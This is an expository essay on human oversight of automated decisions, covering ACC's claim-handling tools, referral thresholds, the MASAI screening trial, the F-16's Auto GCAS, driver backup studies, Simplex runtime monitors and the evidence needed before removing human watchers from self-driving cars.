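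The system was still running in January 2025. ACC (2025) confirmed that it could accept or hold claims but not decline them. ACC had expected automation to free staff for complex cases. But a review for the government, Finity Consulting's *External Review of Accident Compensation Corporation* (2025), found that the rehabilitation of injured people had got worse, and attributed this partly to a loss of focus on managing claims. Time saved in one department does not automatically become available to another, though this finding does not show whether the cover system itself works well.

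ACC has since built a tool with the opposite purpose. Bradley (2026), in *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider*, reports that a large language model now reads the files of people who receive weekly payments for minor injuries such as sprains, looking for claims that staff might suspend. ACC was under pressure to reduce its number of long-term claimants. RNZ (2025), the public broadcaster, had reported a goal of 11,675 claimants leaving in a year, up from a record 8,000.

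ACC stresses that the new tool only flags cases and that people make every decision. Claimants depend much more on the human check here than in the cover system, because a mistake that gets past it can stop someone's income. On an organisation chart the new tool still looks safer, because no person sees most cover decisions. During the trial, the tool sorted claims into "suspend", "client on track" and "cannot assess". Staff who referred a claim to a clinical advisor had to ask why the incapacity might be unrelated to the injury, although the standard question for the advisor was more neutral.

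Clinical advisors recommended suspending about 15% of the claims that staff selected by hand and 23.5% of those the tool flagged. The tool may be better at finding people who no longer qualify, or the flag itself may make advisors more willing to recommend suspension. ACC could test these explanations by mixing in unflagged claims without telling the advisors which were which.

Critics have linked the tool to a steep rise in suspension letters, from 17,310 in 2021 to 68,147 in the first ten months of 2026. The tool can't explain much of that rise. It had flagged about 2,100 claims, and ACC left half of them unchanged (Walton, 2026, *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions*), so at most about 1,050 suspensions could have come from it. ACC also says that it now sends the letter for routine reasons, such as an expired medical certificate. But ACC could not say how many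 of the changed claims had gained support and how many had lost it, and the human check can't be judged without those numbers.

### When to refer a case

The cover system is an example of referral by confidence, in which the machine settles the clear cases and passes on the rest. The threshold should depend on more than how often the machine is wrong. Let q be the chance that the machine is wrong about a case, h the chance that the person would be wrong about the same case, C the cost of a wrong decision and r the cost of the person's time. Referring the case is worthwhile if

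q × C > h × C + r, or q > h + r/C

Suppose a wrong acceptance costs $250, a staff check costs $5, and staff are wrong about 0.3% of the cases they check. The machine should then refer a case to staff when its own chance of error is above 2.3%, which is the 0.3% staff error rate plus 2% for the cost of the check ($5 divided by $250). If staff would get 20% of the doubtful cases wrong, the limit rises to 22%, because checking those cases would prevent fewer errors.

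ACC's technical summary shows what different thresholds do in practice. It tested them on some 128,000 diagnoses from late 2016. Scaled down to 10,000 cases, the results are:

| Acceptance threshold | Accepted by machine | Referred to staff | Accepted but later declined | Later declined among the last 1,000 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.71% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 1 |
| 99.43% | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10 | 4 |
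| 99.09% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 17 | 7 |
| 97.73% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 15 |

The last column is a better guide to whether to lower the threshold further than the overall share of the machine's acceptances that stand, which is still 99.65% at the lowest threshold. Lowering the threshold from 99.09% to 97.73% saves staff 1,000 cases but lets through 15 that ACC later declined, a rate of 1.5%, and the rate would be higher for the next thousand. Most of these later declines came from information that arrived after the claim, such as a changed diagnosis, so a person would probably have accepted many of them too.

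The rule works only if the machine's confidence scores are accurate. They were accurate in the bottom row, where the last thousand cases had scores between 97.73% and 99.09%. The expected failure rate was therefore between 0.9% and 2.3%, and the actual rate was 1.5%.

Staff capacity helped to set ACC's threshold for accepting claims automatically. ACC started cautiously, with the machine accepting 70% of ordinary claims, but the remaining 30% put the cover teams under heavy pressure. ACC lowered the threshold after four weeks and again in early 2019, until the machine accepted 90%. This was reasonable because ACC had evidence that the automatic decisions were accurate. A hospital or court with the same backlog would be tempted to lower its threshold even without such evidence.

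### Mammograms with one reader or two

The strongest test of referral in medicine is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the usual kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, two read those scored 10, and the radiologists could see the system's findings. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual screening, and took 44% fewer readings.

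More detections could simply mean that the system found harmless tumours, so Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet*, reported interval cancers, which are found between a clear screening and the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that the AI group did not do noticeably worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, with the same rate of false alarms.

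A radiologist still looked at every image in MASAI, so the trial shows that a machine can determine how much human attention a case gets, but not whether it could clear the low-risk women alone. The trial also combined two changes, the sorting and the marks on the images, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

### Confident errors and hard caseloads

Referring low-confidence cases to a person protects against mistakes in those cases, but nobody checks the mistakes a machine makes with high confidence. The ACC review found that most wrongly accepted claims described an accident that could not have caused the injury. The model cannot detect this, and it gives a high score to a claim with a common diagnosis, prompt filing and a reliable clinic. After testing turned up injuries from ordinary bodily functions, the developers added words such as "yawn" to the list of words that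 lower a claim's score, but this only helps with claims that contain those words.

Such errors are found only if somebody checks cases in which the machine had high confidence. ACC's staff checked about 650 automatic acceptances a week, and after 37,000 checks they had found 7 that were wrong. At that rate, about 220 of the first year's 1.18 million acceptances would have been wrong. The true number may be higher, because people tend to miss errors when they find only one in about 5,000 cases. An ACC procedure also creates a check when a score is just above the threshold, which helps detect a badly set threshold but is a poor way to find high-confidence errors. A random sample of all acceptances would cover both. In MASAI, interval cancers revealed such errors without a search, because missed tumours eventually become apparent.

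The other weakness is in the work left for people. Suppose that in 10,000 cases, 9,000 are easy and take two minutes each, and 1,000 are hard and take twenty. The easy cases take 300 hours in total and the hard ones 333. A machine that handles all the easy cases has automated 90% of the caseload but only 47% of the work, so cutting the staff by 90% would soon create a backlog. The remaining staff also no longer get easy cases between the hard ones, and after a year they may forget what an ordinary case looks like. New recruits have no simple cases to learn on.

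Yet a concentrated caseload has one advantage, which is that bad claims are no longer rare among the cases staff see. If 4% of claims fail, as ACC's overall figures suggest, staff who review all of 10,000 claims see 400 bad ones. If a machine first accepts 9,000 of those claims, including 32 bad ones, staff review the remaining 1,000, and 368 of them, more than a third, are bad. Staff could get some ordinary cases back, for practice and comparison, without losing much of this advantage.

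When a person decides which cases to hand over to a machine, the most accurate machine may be the wrong one to build. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this problem. The person and the machine each see only some of the facts, and the person hands over the types of cases on which the machine does better on average. The penalty is the square of the error.

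Imagine an assistant that decides how much to pay for flights. A business trip is always worth $1,000. A private trip is worth $200 when the market is slack and $600 when it is tight. The traveller knows which kind of trip it is but not the state of the market, while the assistant has data only on the market. If all four situations are equally common, the assistant with the best average accuracy pays $600 in a slack market and $800 in a tight one, so it is always off by $400 or $200. The traveller has no reason to use it, because she could pay $1,000 for business trips and $400 for private ones and never be off by more than $200. An assistant built only for private trips would pay $200 or $600, which is right for every private trip. It would pay far too little for business trips, but the traveller would not use it for those.

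Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best machine of this kind is computationally hard in general, though not in several common cases. They also simulate a designer who keeps retraining the machine on the cases people actually give it. Retraining did not always find the best design, but it often came close. The main difficulty may be that they assume people know, for each type of case, whether the machine is better than they are.

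### Judgement when there is time

Someone chose ACC's threshold at a desk, with test results and several weeks to reconsider. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Michael Santoro argues that even decisions about lethal force should be made more like this. He describes soldiers who are told of a threat in a white van and then see a white van. If they attack every white van they will kill civilians, but if they wait for certainty they will miss real attackers. How to balance the two errors is a question of law and policy, and he thinks it is a mistake to leave it to whoever is on duty.

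The balance can be written as a rule. If p is the probability that the van is a threat, A the harm of attacking an innocent one and M the harm of missing a real one, then attacking does less expected harm only if

p > A / (A + M)

A commander who considers acting when action isn't needed nine times as bad as failing to act when it is should require a probability above 90% that action is needed. People can debate this ratio in advance, write it down and answer for it later, but a crew with one minute to decide cannot do any of this.

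Critics reply that combat is too varied for rules made in advance. Santoro answers that if a situation is too new for a model with extensive data, a tired operator is unlikely to do better. That holds when both have the same information, but it is weaker when the operator can see something the system cannot, such as children getting out of the van. People can also sometimes tell that a situation is strange even when they don't know what to do about it. A right to stop the attack would let operators act on what they notice without having to be better than the system at identifying targets.

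Santoro would keep people in the field to watch for signs that the whole system is drifting, such as an unusual pattern of engagements. They would still be monitoring for something rare, but a total is easier to check than a stream of single decisions, and software can do much of the comparing. The comparison of orders in and orders out that Knight Capital lacked is an example of such a check.

People can also judge decisions after they are made. A reviewer can spend an afternoon on one case, ask for documents the machine never had and look at a hundred similar cases together. But complaints will not bring every error to the reviewer. A claimant whose payments have stopped may ask for a review if they are well enough and know they can, but one whose claim ACC wrongly accepted will not complain. ACC therefore needs its weekly sample to find errors that benefit claimants.

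The harder a decision is to undo, the more of the judgement people have to exercise before they switch the machine on. If a system wrongly suspends a payment, a reviewer can restore it, though perhaps too late for the recipient to pay the rent. After a mistaken missile launch, reviewers can only improve the settings for next time.

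## Automatic monitors and safe stops in place of a human watcher

A program can compare a speed with a limit a hundred times a second for years, without the lapses that boredom causes in people, so designers can often have a machine do the monitoring. In one design, a person does the work and an automatic guard intervenes if an accident is about to happen. In another, a complex machine does the work and the guard is a second machine simple enough for engineers to verify.

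### The person acts and the machine guards

The idea of having a machine monitor a person goes back at least to Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry's *Flight-Deck Automation: Promises and Problems* (1980), which treated control and monitoring as separate jobs, either of which a designer could automate. An autopilot automates control and leaves the pilot to monitor. With a ground-proximity alarm, the pilot still flies while the machine does some of the monitoring, which keeps the pilot's attention and skill in use.

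Bainbridge describes protections against human error that range from simple interlocks to complex computation. Unless the actions must follow a fixed order, she advises checking their effects rather than the actions themselves, because people can reach the same result in different ways.

Automatic emergency braking in cars works like this. Drivers can drive in their own style while the system measures the gap to whatever is ahead and calculates how hard the car would have to brake. For a stationary obstacle,

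required braking = speed² / (2 × gap)

An automatic monitor that steps in when a person fails to act has to balance needless interventions against late ones. A car approaching a stopped van at 15 m/s (54 km/h) must decelerate at 2.8 m/s² to stop within 40 metres, which is ordinary braking, and at about 6 m/s² to stop within 19 metres. A system that braked at 40 metres would often interrupt drivers who were about to brake or change lanes anyway, and a needless emergency stop can cause a rear-end crash. At 19 metres the driver has very probably not seen the van, but the car is only 1.3 seconds away from it and may not be able to stop in time on a wet road.

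### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

A student pilot in Arizona passed out during a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. His instructor, flying nearby, kept radioing him to recover. Shapiro writes in *Point of Recovery* that the student was less than four seconds from death when the aircraft rolled upright and climbed. The instructor was an alert expert who understood what was wrong, but he could do nothing except call over the radio.

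A wingman can sometimes wake an unconscious pilot by shouting. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a pilot who passed out in December 2025 and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before his wingman's repeated calls woke him. Taiwan's F-16s did not yet have the system that saved the student.

That system is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which Lockheed Martin developed with NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). It works in four steps:

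1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain.
2. In flight, the computer locates the aircraft by satellite and inertial navigation and finds the highest points ahead on the map.
3. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it started to pull up now.
4. When that path touches the terrain, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g, and then returns control to the pilot.

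The pilot first gets a warning sound and sees chevrons converging on the display, and can override the system.

Shapiro lists the system's requirements in order of priority. First, it must do no harm, which includes staying within the limits of the aircraft and pilot. Second, it must not interfere with the pilot's flying. Third, it must prevent collisions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

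The F-16's history explains this unexpected order. Air Force Magazine reports that the aircraft had already received six different warning systems with no change in its accident rate per flight hour. Warnings could not help an unconscious pilot, and they often came so early that conscious pilots ignored them or switched the systems off.

AFRL therefore had pilots dive toward the ground at many angles and found that they did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. Auto GCAS acts when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, which is too late for a pilot to recover unaided but early enough for the computer. An alert pilot would nearly always have pulled up already, so the late trigger distinguishes a deliberate low pass from an accident without having to infer the pilot's intent.

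Some false alarms remain. A pilot quoted by the website Fighter Sweep recalled three needless pull-ups in 1,000 hours of flying by his squadron, and complaints from pilots strafing ground targets. At that rate, 600 aircraft each flying 250 hours a year would make 450 needless pull-ups a year. This estimate is rough, since it relies on one pilot's memory and assumed flying hours. But real saves have averaged about one a year, so even slight harm from each needless pull-up could cancel out much of the guard's benefit.

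The system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to the latest count, in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. An earlier AFRL count, whose most recent save was in July 2020, listed 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. For comparison, Edwards AFB's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that 34 controllable US Air Force F-16s crashed into the ground between 1992 and 2004, causing 24 deaths.

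The manufacturer's count of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent, so it does not give a success rate. AFRL's claim that the system can prevent 98% of fatal crashes of this kind is a developer's estimate. Even so, the outcome without the system is unusually clear in a case like the student's, because he regained consciousness only when the aircraft was already recovering.

### A backup for distracted drivers

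At Delft University of Technology, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues tested a similar idea for cars in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (2020). The person drives, an eye tracker checks whether they are looking at the road, and the automation takes over only when they are not.

Ninety-one students used a simple desktop driving simulator for under three minutes while doing a memory task on a laptop beside it. Some supervised an automated car, some drove manually, and the rest drove with one of two automatic backups. The "eyes-only" backup took over whenever a driver looked away for too long, steering to the centre of the lane and gradually slowing down. The "eyes-plus-context" backup took over only if the driver had looked away for too long and the car was also predicted to leave the road within about one second or hit something within about five seconds.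 A fallen tree appeared after one minute and a stalled motorcycle after two, and the researchers had programmed the automation to drive through both.

| | Supervised automation | Eyes-only backup | Eyes-plus-context backup | Manual driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time distracted | 75% | 52% | 56% | 53% |
| Time under backup control | – | 56% | 17% | – |
| Collisions with the obstacles | not reported | 12 of 52 | 33 of 50 | 0 of 24 |

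Drivers with a backup were about as distracted as manual drivers, and much less distracted than those who supervised. Adding context cut the time under automatic control by more than two-thirds. Drivers who could see when the backup was active rated it 6.3 out of 10 with context and 3.9 without.

Cabrall and colleagues report that drivers failed to respond to 16 of 52 obstacles when supervising, but failed to notice or try to avoid only 3 of 102 when they had a backup. These figures are hard to compare because the first counts cases in which the driver neither steered nor braked, while the second counts only collisions in which the experimenter thought the driver was not trying to avoid the obstacle.

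More worryingly, drivers with a backup hit 45 of the 102 obstacles, while manual drivers hit none. Eighteen of these collisions came from malfunctions in the experimental system. In 19 others, the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not regain control from the automation. A programming error had doubled the time drivers had to look at the road before regaining control, from two seconds to four. The motorcycle appeared only about two seconds ahead, so a driver who looked up at that moment could not regain control in time to avoid it.

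Cabrall and colleagues conclude that adding context reduced needless interventions without making driving less safe, based on the time cars spent off the road and drivers' own ratings. However, there were more collisions with added context than with the eyes-only backup. Malfunctions may explain some of the difference, and the eyes-only backup slowed cars for much of the drive, which probably made obstacles easier to avoid. The researchers ask readers to treat the results only as comparisons between conditions. It is fair to conclude that the backup kept people driving but did not yet protect them.

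In half of the backup conditions, the researchers hid the backup and let participants believe they were driving an ordinary car, because they reasoned that people cannot rely on a system they don't know about. Hiding it made no measurable difference to distraction, but under three minutes is hardly long enough to learn to rely on a backup. A carmaker also could not keep such a system secret from its customers for long.

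### A simple monitor for a complex controller

When a machine does the work, engineers can have another machine check it. A runtime monitor is a separate, usually simpler, system that checks the main one while it runs and can stop or replace it. A well-known way to build one is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a plain controller that can only keep the system safe, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. Many times a second, they go through the same cycle:

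1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where the system could be by the time the plain controller could take effect, if the command went ahead.
3. It checks whether the plain controller could still bring the system to safety from there.
4. If so, the command goes through. If not, the plain controller takes over.

Suppose a driverless van is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) toward a stationary lorry. Its plain controller can only brake in a straight line, at 6 m/s², and up to half a second can pass between a check and the moment the brakes take hold. If the complex controller's proposed command is to accelerate at 2 m/s², the van's maximum, the van will cover 10.25 metres in that half-second and reach 21 m/s. It then needs 21²/(2 × 6), or 36.75 metres, to stop. With a 3-metre margin, the total distance needed is 50 metres.

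The monitor therefore lets the van accelerate when the lorry is 60 metres away but not when it is 45 metres away. At 45 metres, it can still accept a proposal from the complex controller to brake at 2 m/s², because the van would slow to 19 m/s in the half-second and need only about 43 metres in all, including the margin. The monitor only has to check that the command leaves room to stop, not that it is the best command.

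Engineers can prove that the van will not hit the lorry. The van starts far enough away to stop, and the monitor accepts a command only if the plain controller could still stop the van afterwards. At each later check, either the new command passes the same test or the plain controller takes over with enough room to stop. The proof depends only on the distance, speed, delay and braking, so it holds whatever the complex controller does.

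Engineers have no comparable proof for a neural network that drives from camera images. Its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers, and nobody can write down the right response to every possible image. Engineers can test the network, but they would need an enormous amount of driving to show by testing alone that failures are rare enough.

The proof about the van still depends on its assumptions. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the van at only 3 m/s², a van that was accelerating when the plain controller took over at 50 metres would hit the lorry at about 51 km/h. Engineers could always assume wet roads, but the van would then need a gap of 87 metres instead of 50, and in traffic other drivers would keep cutting into it.

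The proof also assumes that the monitor receives the correct distance, and measuring that distance can be the hardest part on a road. If the sensors do not detect the lorry, the monitor has no distance to use in its calculation. Simplex is therefore easier to apply where instruments measure the danger directly, as a thermometer does in a chemical reactor.

Auto GCAS has much the same structure, with a pilot in place of the complex controller. Its plain controller performs one manoeuvre, a roll and pull-up, and the computer checks whether that manoeuvre would still clear the ground. Shapiro reports that testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 flights without a failure. They could not have tested everything a fighter pilot might do as thoroughly as they tested this one manoeuvre.

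### Safe states

The plain controller needs a safe state to put the system in. This is a condition that the system can enter by itself and in which harm is unlikely, such as a lift held by its brakes or a chemical process with its feed shut off.

For a driverless car the safe state is a stop, and the car has to reach it without human help:

1. The car detects a fault in itself, or conditions it was not built for, such as thick fog.
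2. It determines which of its sensors, computers and brakes still work.
3. It chooses the best stopping place it can still reach, preferably off the road but otherwise in its own lane.
4. It turns on its hazard lights, slows down, stops and holds the brakes.
5. It notifies remote staff, who can send help, but it does not wait for them before it stops.

The car has to carry out most of a safe stop after something has already broken, so the roadside is a dependable safe state only if the car can reach it with a fault. The car therefore needs backups for braking, steering and power, and it should keep an up-to-date stopping path ready in case the main computer fails.

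An aircraft in flight cannot be shut down, so Bainbridge uses it as her example of a system that has to be stabilised instead. The F-16 is an extreme case because its designers deliberately made it unstable, and computers have to adjust its control surfaces constantly to keep it flying. Climbing with the wings level keeps the aircraft safe for a while, but somebody still has to land it before the fuel runs out.

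Since 2020 Garmin has offered Autoland, a system that can land certain light aircraft in an emergency. It has to find a suitable runway, descend to it, touch down and stop, so engineers have much more to verify than they would in a system that only brakes.

### How these designs fail

A guard gives much less protection if it shares parts with the machine or person it is guarding. Suppose a controller fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and its monitor misses 1% of those failures. If the two fail independently, the monitor misses a dangerous failure once in a million hours. But suppose 10% of the controller's failures start in a camera that the monitor also uses, and the monitor misses all of these and 1% of the rest. It then misses a failure once in about 92,000 hours. Even if it caught every failure that didn't start in the camera, this would only improve to once in 100,000 hours.

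Auto GCAS depends on other systems in the aircraft. After a Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, many people asked why it did not have Auto GCAS. A former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that the crash should not simply be blamed on its absence, because Auto GCAS uses data from the aircraft's mission computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed. A bad sensor can also make an automatic system act when it should not. On the Boeing 737 MAX, one faulty sensor could cause the aircraft to push its own nose down.

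Monitors also protect only against the hazards their designers specified. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's path with stored terrain, so it does not detect other aircraft, and its pull-up could cause a mid-air collision. Air Force Magazine reports that AFRL developed a second system to prevent mid-air collisions, with nine possible manoeuvres, and then had to combine the two and decide which takes priority when their commands conflict. Each additional hazard a monitor covers makes it more complex, although engineers chose a separate monitor because it was simple enough to verify.

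The safe state can itself be dangerous. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The driverless car stopped, but its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, but here the car should have stayed still. Stopping can also be the wrong choice in a tunnel with a fire or on a level crossing. Designers therefore have to specify where the machine may stop, and those rules need the same scrutiny as the rest of the monitor.

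Finally, people may start to rely on the guard. A driver who trusts the emergency brakes may spend more time on the phone, so that brakes meant only for emergencies are needed routinely. Auto GCAS gives pilots little reason to rely on it this way, because nobody would choose a violent pull-up half a second before disaster as a routine way to fly. A guard that acted earlier and more gently would be more comfortable, but it would also be easier to rely on.

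Pilots want to be able to overrule the guard too. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, raises this as an issue for similar systems in airliners, because pilots insist on final authority. An override protects them when the map or a sensor is wrong, but a disoriented pilot may feel certain that the aircraft is climbing and cancel the pull-up that would have saved it.

### Who watches the alarm

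Bainbridge wants automatic alarms to do the monitoring because people cannot sustain it, but she asks who will notice when an alarm stops working. An operator who has not heard the alarm for a year will probably assume that nothing has gone wrong. She suggests "alarms on alarms" if necessary, but then somebody or something has to check the second alarm. She also warns that too many flashing red lights confuse people.

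If a system has a safe state, engineers can design it so that nobody has to check whether its monitor is working. The monitor sends a pulse several times a second while it is working properly, and a simple relay shuts the machine down if the pulses stop. A broken monitor therefore stops the machine, just as a dangerous reading would.

This would not work in an F-16, where shutting down the flight computer would cause a crash. Edwards AFB reports that pilots instead have a checklist item to make sure Auto GCAS is on. If it fails later in the flight, the pilot is still flying the aircraft and is no worse off than before the system existed, unless he or she has come to depend on it. If a driverless machine's monitor fails silently, there may be nobody to notice the next fault.

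Bainbridge's demand that "automatic systems should fail obviously" applies to the main controller as well as the monitor. A good backup can make an unreliable main controller look reliable. If the backup controller rescues an automated van twice a week, the passengers feel some firm braking and the company has no crashes to investigate. The system should therefore record every rescue and alert engineers when rescues become more frequent. A backup that drivers don't know about can also hide their own mistakes from them. They may not need a dashboard light at the moment it steps in, but without any feedback they cannot learn that they keep looking away too long.

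Bainbridge wanted automatic controllers to monitor the process for unusual movements, because a controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, a controller might open a cooling valve further to make up for a clogging pipe. An alarm on the valve's position would reveal the clog while there was still time to clear it.

She also passes on a suggestion, which she calls "ironic but sensible", to connect the most important readings directly to instruments and use computer displays only for the details. Operators would then still have the readings they need to recognise a computer failure.

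## How reliable a machine must be before the human watcher can be removed

A company can spend its safety budget on better watchers or on a machine that needs them less. Suppose a machine fails ten times per million hours and its watcher catches three of those failures, so the other seven cause harm. Halving the failure rate and removing the watcher would reduce the seven to five. The company also has to pay a watcher for every machine and shift, whereas a design improvement goes into every copy of the machine.

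The researchers who divided the supervisor's difficulties into four problems would generally wait to remove the human watcher from high-stakes work until the machine makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient expert. People would still be complacent about a machine that reliable, but this would no longer matter. Drivers, for example, do not check whether an automatic gearbox has chosen the right gear, and they do not need to.

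This argument conflates two standards that can be far apart, "near perfect" and "better than human". One of the researchers' examples is a program that predicted US Supreme Court rulings correctly 75% of the time, while a group of 83 legal experts managed 60%. The program is still wrong in a quarter of cases, and a complacent user will accept every one of those errors. Complacency is harmless with the gearbox because there is almost nothing to catch, but the best defence of it with the court program is that the user might have done worse by interfering.

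### When a watcher does more harm than good

Multiplying the failure rate by the miss probability leaves out what watchers do while the machine is working properly. A driver may grab the wheel of a car that was steering correctly, or an operator may shut down a healthy plant. With these mistakes included,

harm with a watcher = failures × miss probability + needless interventions × their chance of harm

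If every uncorrected failure does harm, the harm without a watcher is simply the number of failures. The watcher is therefore worth having only if

failures × (1 − miss probability) > needless interventions × their chance of harm

In an illustrative example, a machine fails once in a million hours of operation, and the watcher has a 30% chance of catching the failure, which prevents 0.3 harms on average. The watcher also intervenes needlessly 100 times, and 1% of those interventions do harm, which adds 1 harm. The total is 1.7 harms with the watcher and 1 without, and even a watcher who caught every failure would only reduce the total to 1.

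The result reverses if, in a million hours, the machine fails more than about 3.3 times or the watcher intervenes needlessly fewer than 30 times. It also reverses if a missed failure does more than about 3.3 times as much damage as a harmful intervention. The watcher should therefore stay if, for example, a missed failure would cause an explosion and a needless intervention only a bruise.

Now suppose that a proficient person doing the same job without the machine would cause 20 harms per million hours. With the same watcher as before, the best arrangement depends on the machine's failure rate:

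| Machine failures per million hours | Harms with a watcher | Harms without a watcher | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71 | 100 | The person does the job |
| 10 | 8 | 10 | The machine does it, with a watcher |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1 | The machine does it alone |

The machine in the middle row is twice as good as a person and still performs better with a watcher. Outperforming a person is a reason to give the machine the job, but deciding whether to remove the watcher requires a second comparison, between the machine alone and the machine with the watcher it would actually have.

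The watcher's performance is the same in every row of the table, which is unrealistic. As the machine improves, the watcher will probably catch a smaller share of its failures, but may also interfere less out of boredom. A watcher who is asleep has no effect on harm, so the only cost of keeping them is their wages.

Developers can estimate some of these quantities from road tests. Kalra and Paddock explain in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, that after a test driver takes over, developers work out what the car would have done otherwise and whether it would have crashed. If it would have continued safely, the takeover was unnecessary. The raw number of takeovers is a poorer guide because better software probably makes test drivers less able to step in when they should, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous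 Vehicles from Road Testing*. A falling number of takeovers may therefore mean that the car has improved, the driver has got worse, or both.

### Better than whom?

"Better than human" usually means better than the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or eighteen years old. Suppose a tenth of drivers cause half of all crashes, and everyone drives the same distance. The other nine-tenths then crash at only 56% of the average rate. A machine that crashes 30% less than average would crash about 26% more than those drivers. It would save lives if it replaced every driver, but could increase deaths if mainly careful drivers bought it.

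The death rate per mile depends as much on the roads and the cars as on the drivers. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) note that the rate in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A machine that drove only on the safest type could have a death rate far below average without driving any better than the people around it.

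In what has been called a "risk subsidy", a manufacturer puts automatic emergency braking in a new car and then adds an automated driver that is slightly worse than a person. The car is still safer than the national fleet, which includes many older vehicles without such brakes. The company can therefore advertise it as safer than human driving, even though its owner would be safer driving it by hand. The fair comparison is with a person driving the same car on the same roads.

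How much better than a person the machine should be depends partly on what people will accept. Koopman and Widen cite a survey finding that people might tolerate automated cars four to five times as safe as human drivers but would broadly accept only cars a hundred times as safe. Others argue for allowing the cars as soon as they are 10% safer than human drivers, because waiting would lead to more deaths. That argument is hard to dismiss if the cars really are 10% safer, but the uncertainty about how safe human drivers are can easily exceed 10%.

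An average also doesn't show the worst case. Human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time, while a faulty software update could cause many severe crashes before the company withdrew it. Nor does an average show who gets hurt. In one of Koopman and Widen's deliberately extreme examples, road deaths fall by half, but everyone the cars harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. They would require lower total harm and also no shift of risk onto vulnerable groups. That rule might block almost any change if it were applied to every group one could define. It is most persuasive where a manufacturer could remove the pattern at reasonable cost, because the victims are then harmed by a problem the company has put off fixing.

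### What a clean record proves

Suppose a machine has run for n miles, or n hours, without a failure. If its true failure rate were F, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − F)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−Fn) when F is small. This falls to 5% when Fn reaches about 3. An engineer can therefore be 95% confident that

failure rate < 3/n

After 3,000 hours without a failure, for example, the machine probably fails less than once in 1,000 hours.

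Kalra and Paddock apply this reasoning to road deaths. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to do that. A single death on the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the fleet's death rate were similar to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, enough for about 96 deaths to occur. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate was no higher.

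These calculations ignore what engineers know about the car before road testing. Zhao and colleagues show how much that knowledge could change the answer. Suppose engineers have verified a simple backup system and start out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. The most pessimistic assumption about the remaining 10% is that the car is only just worse than human drivers, because that is the hardest possibility to rule out. The odds then start at 9 to 1 in the car's favour. Bayesian confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test miles only have to slightly more than double the odds, which takes 69 million miles without a death. If the engineers were only 10% confident at the start, the odds would have to rise 171-fold, which would take 476 million miles without a death. A manufacturer can therefore reduce the required testing by designing the car carefully,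 but also by overstating its initial confidence.

These figures apply only if the car stays the same, and companies keep changing its software. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Waymo had added 50 million driverless miles to its previous safety report. If an update made the car a new machine, 50 million miles without a death would show only that it caused fewer than 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Treating each update as a new machine is too strict, since most of the software carries over from one version to the next, but anyone who adds all the miles together assumes that no update makes the car worse.

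Conditions also change, and millions of miles driven in dry Phoenix are little evidence of how a car will drive on ice. Koopman and Widen warn of events that affect hundreds of cars at once, such as a power cut that puts out the traffic lights or an overloaded mobile network. A calculation that treats every mile as an independent trial will underestimate the danger of such events. Koopman and Widen are also unsure how well minor crashes can predict deaths. The ratio of minor crashes to deaths among human drivers reflects human failings such as speeding and drinking, and a machine that has few minor crashes might still have a rare fault that kills people.

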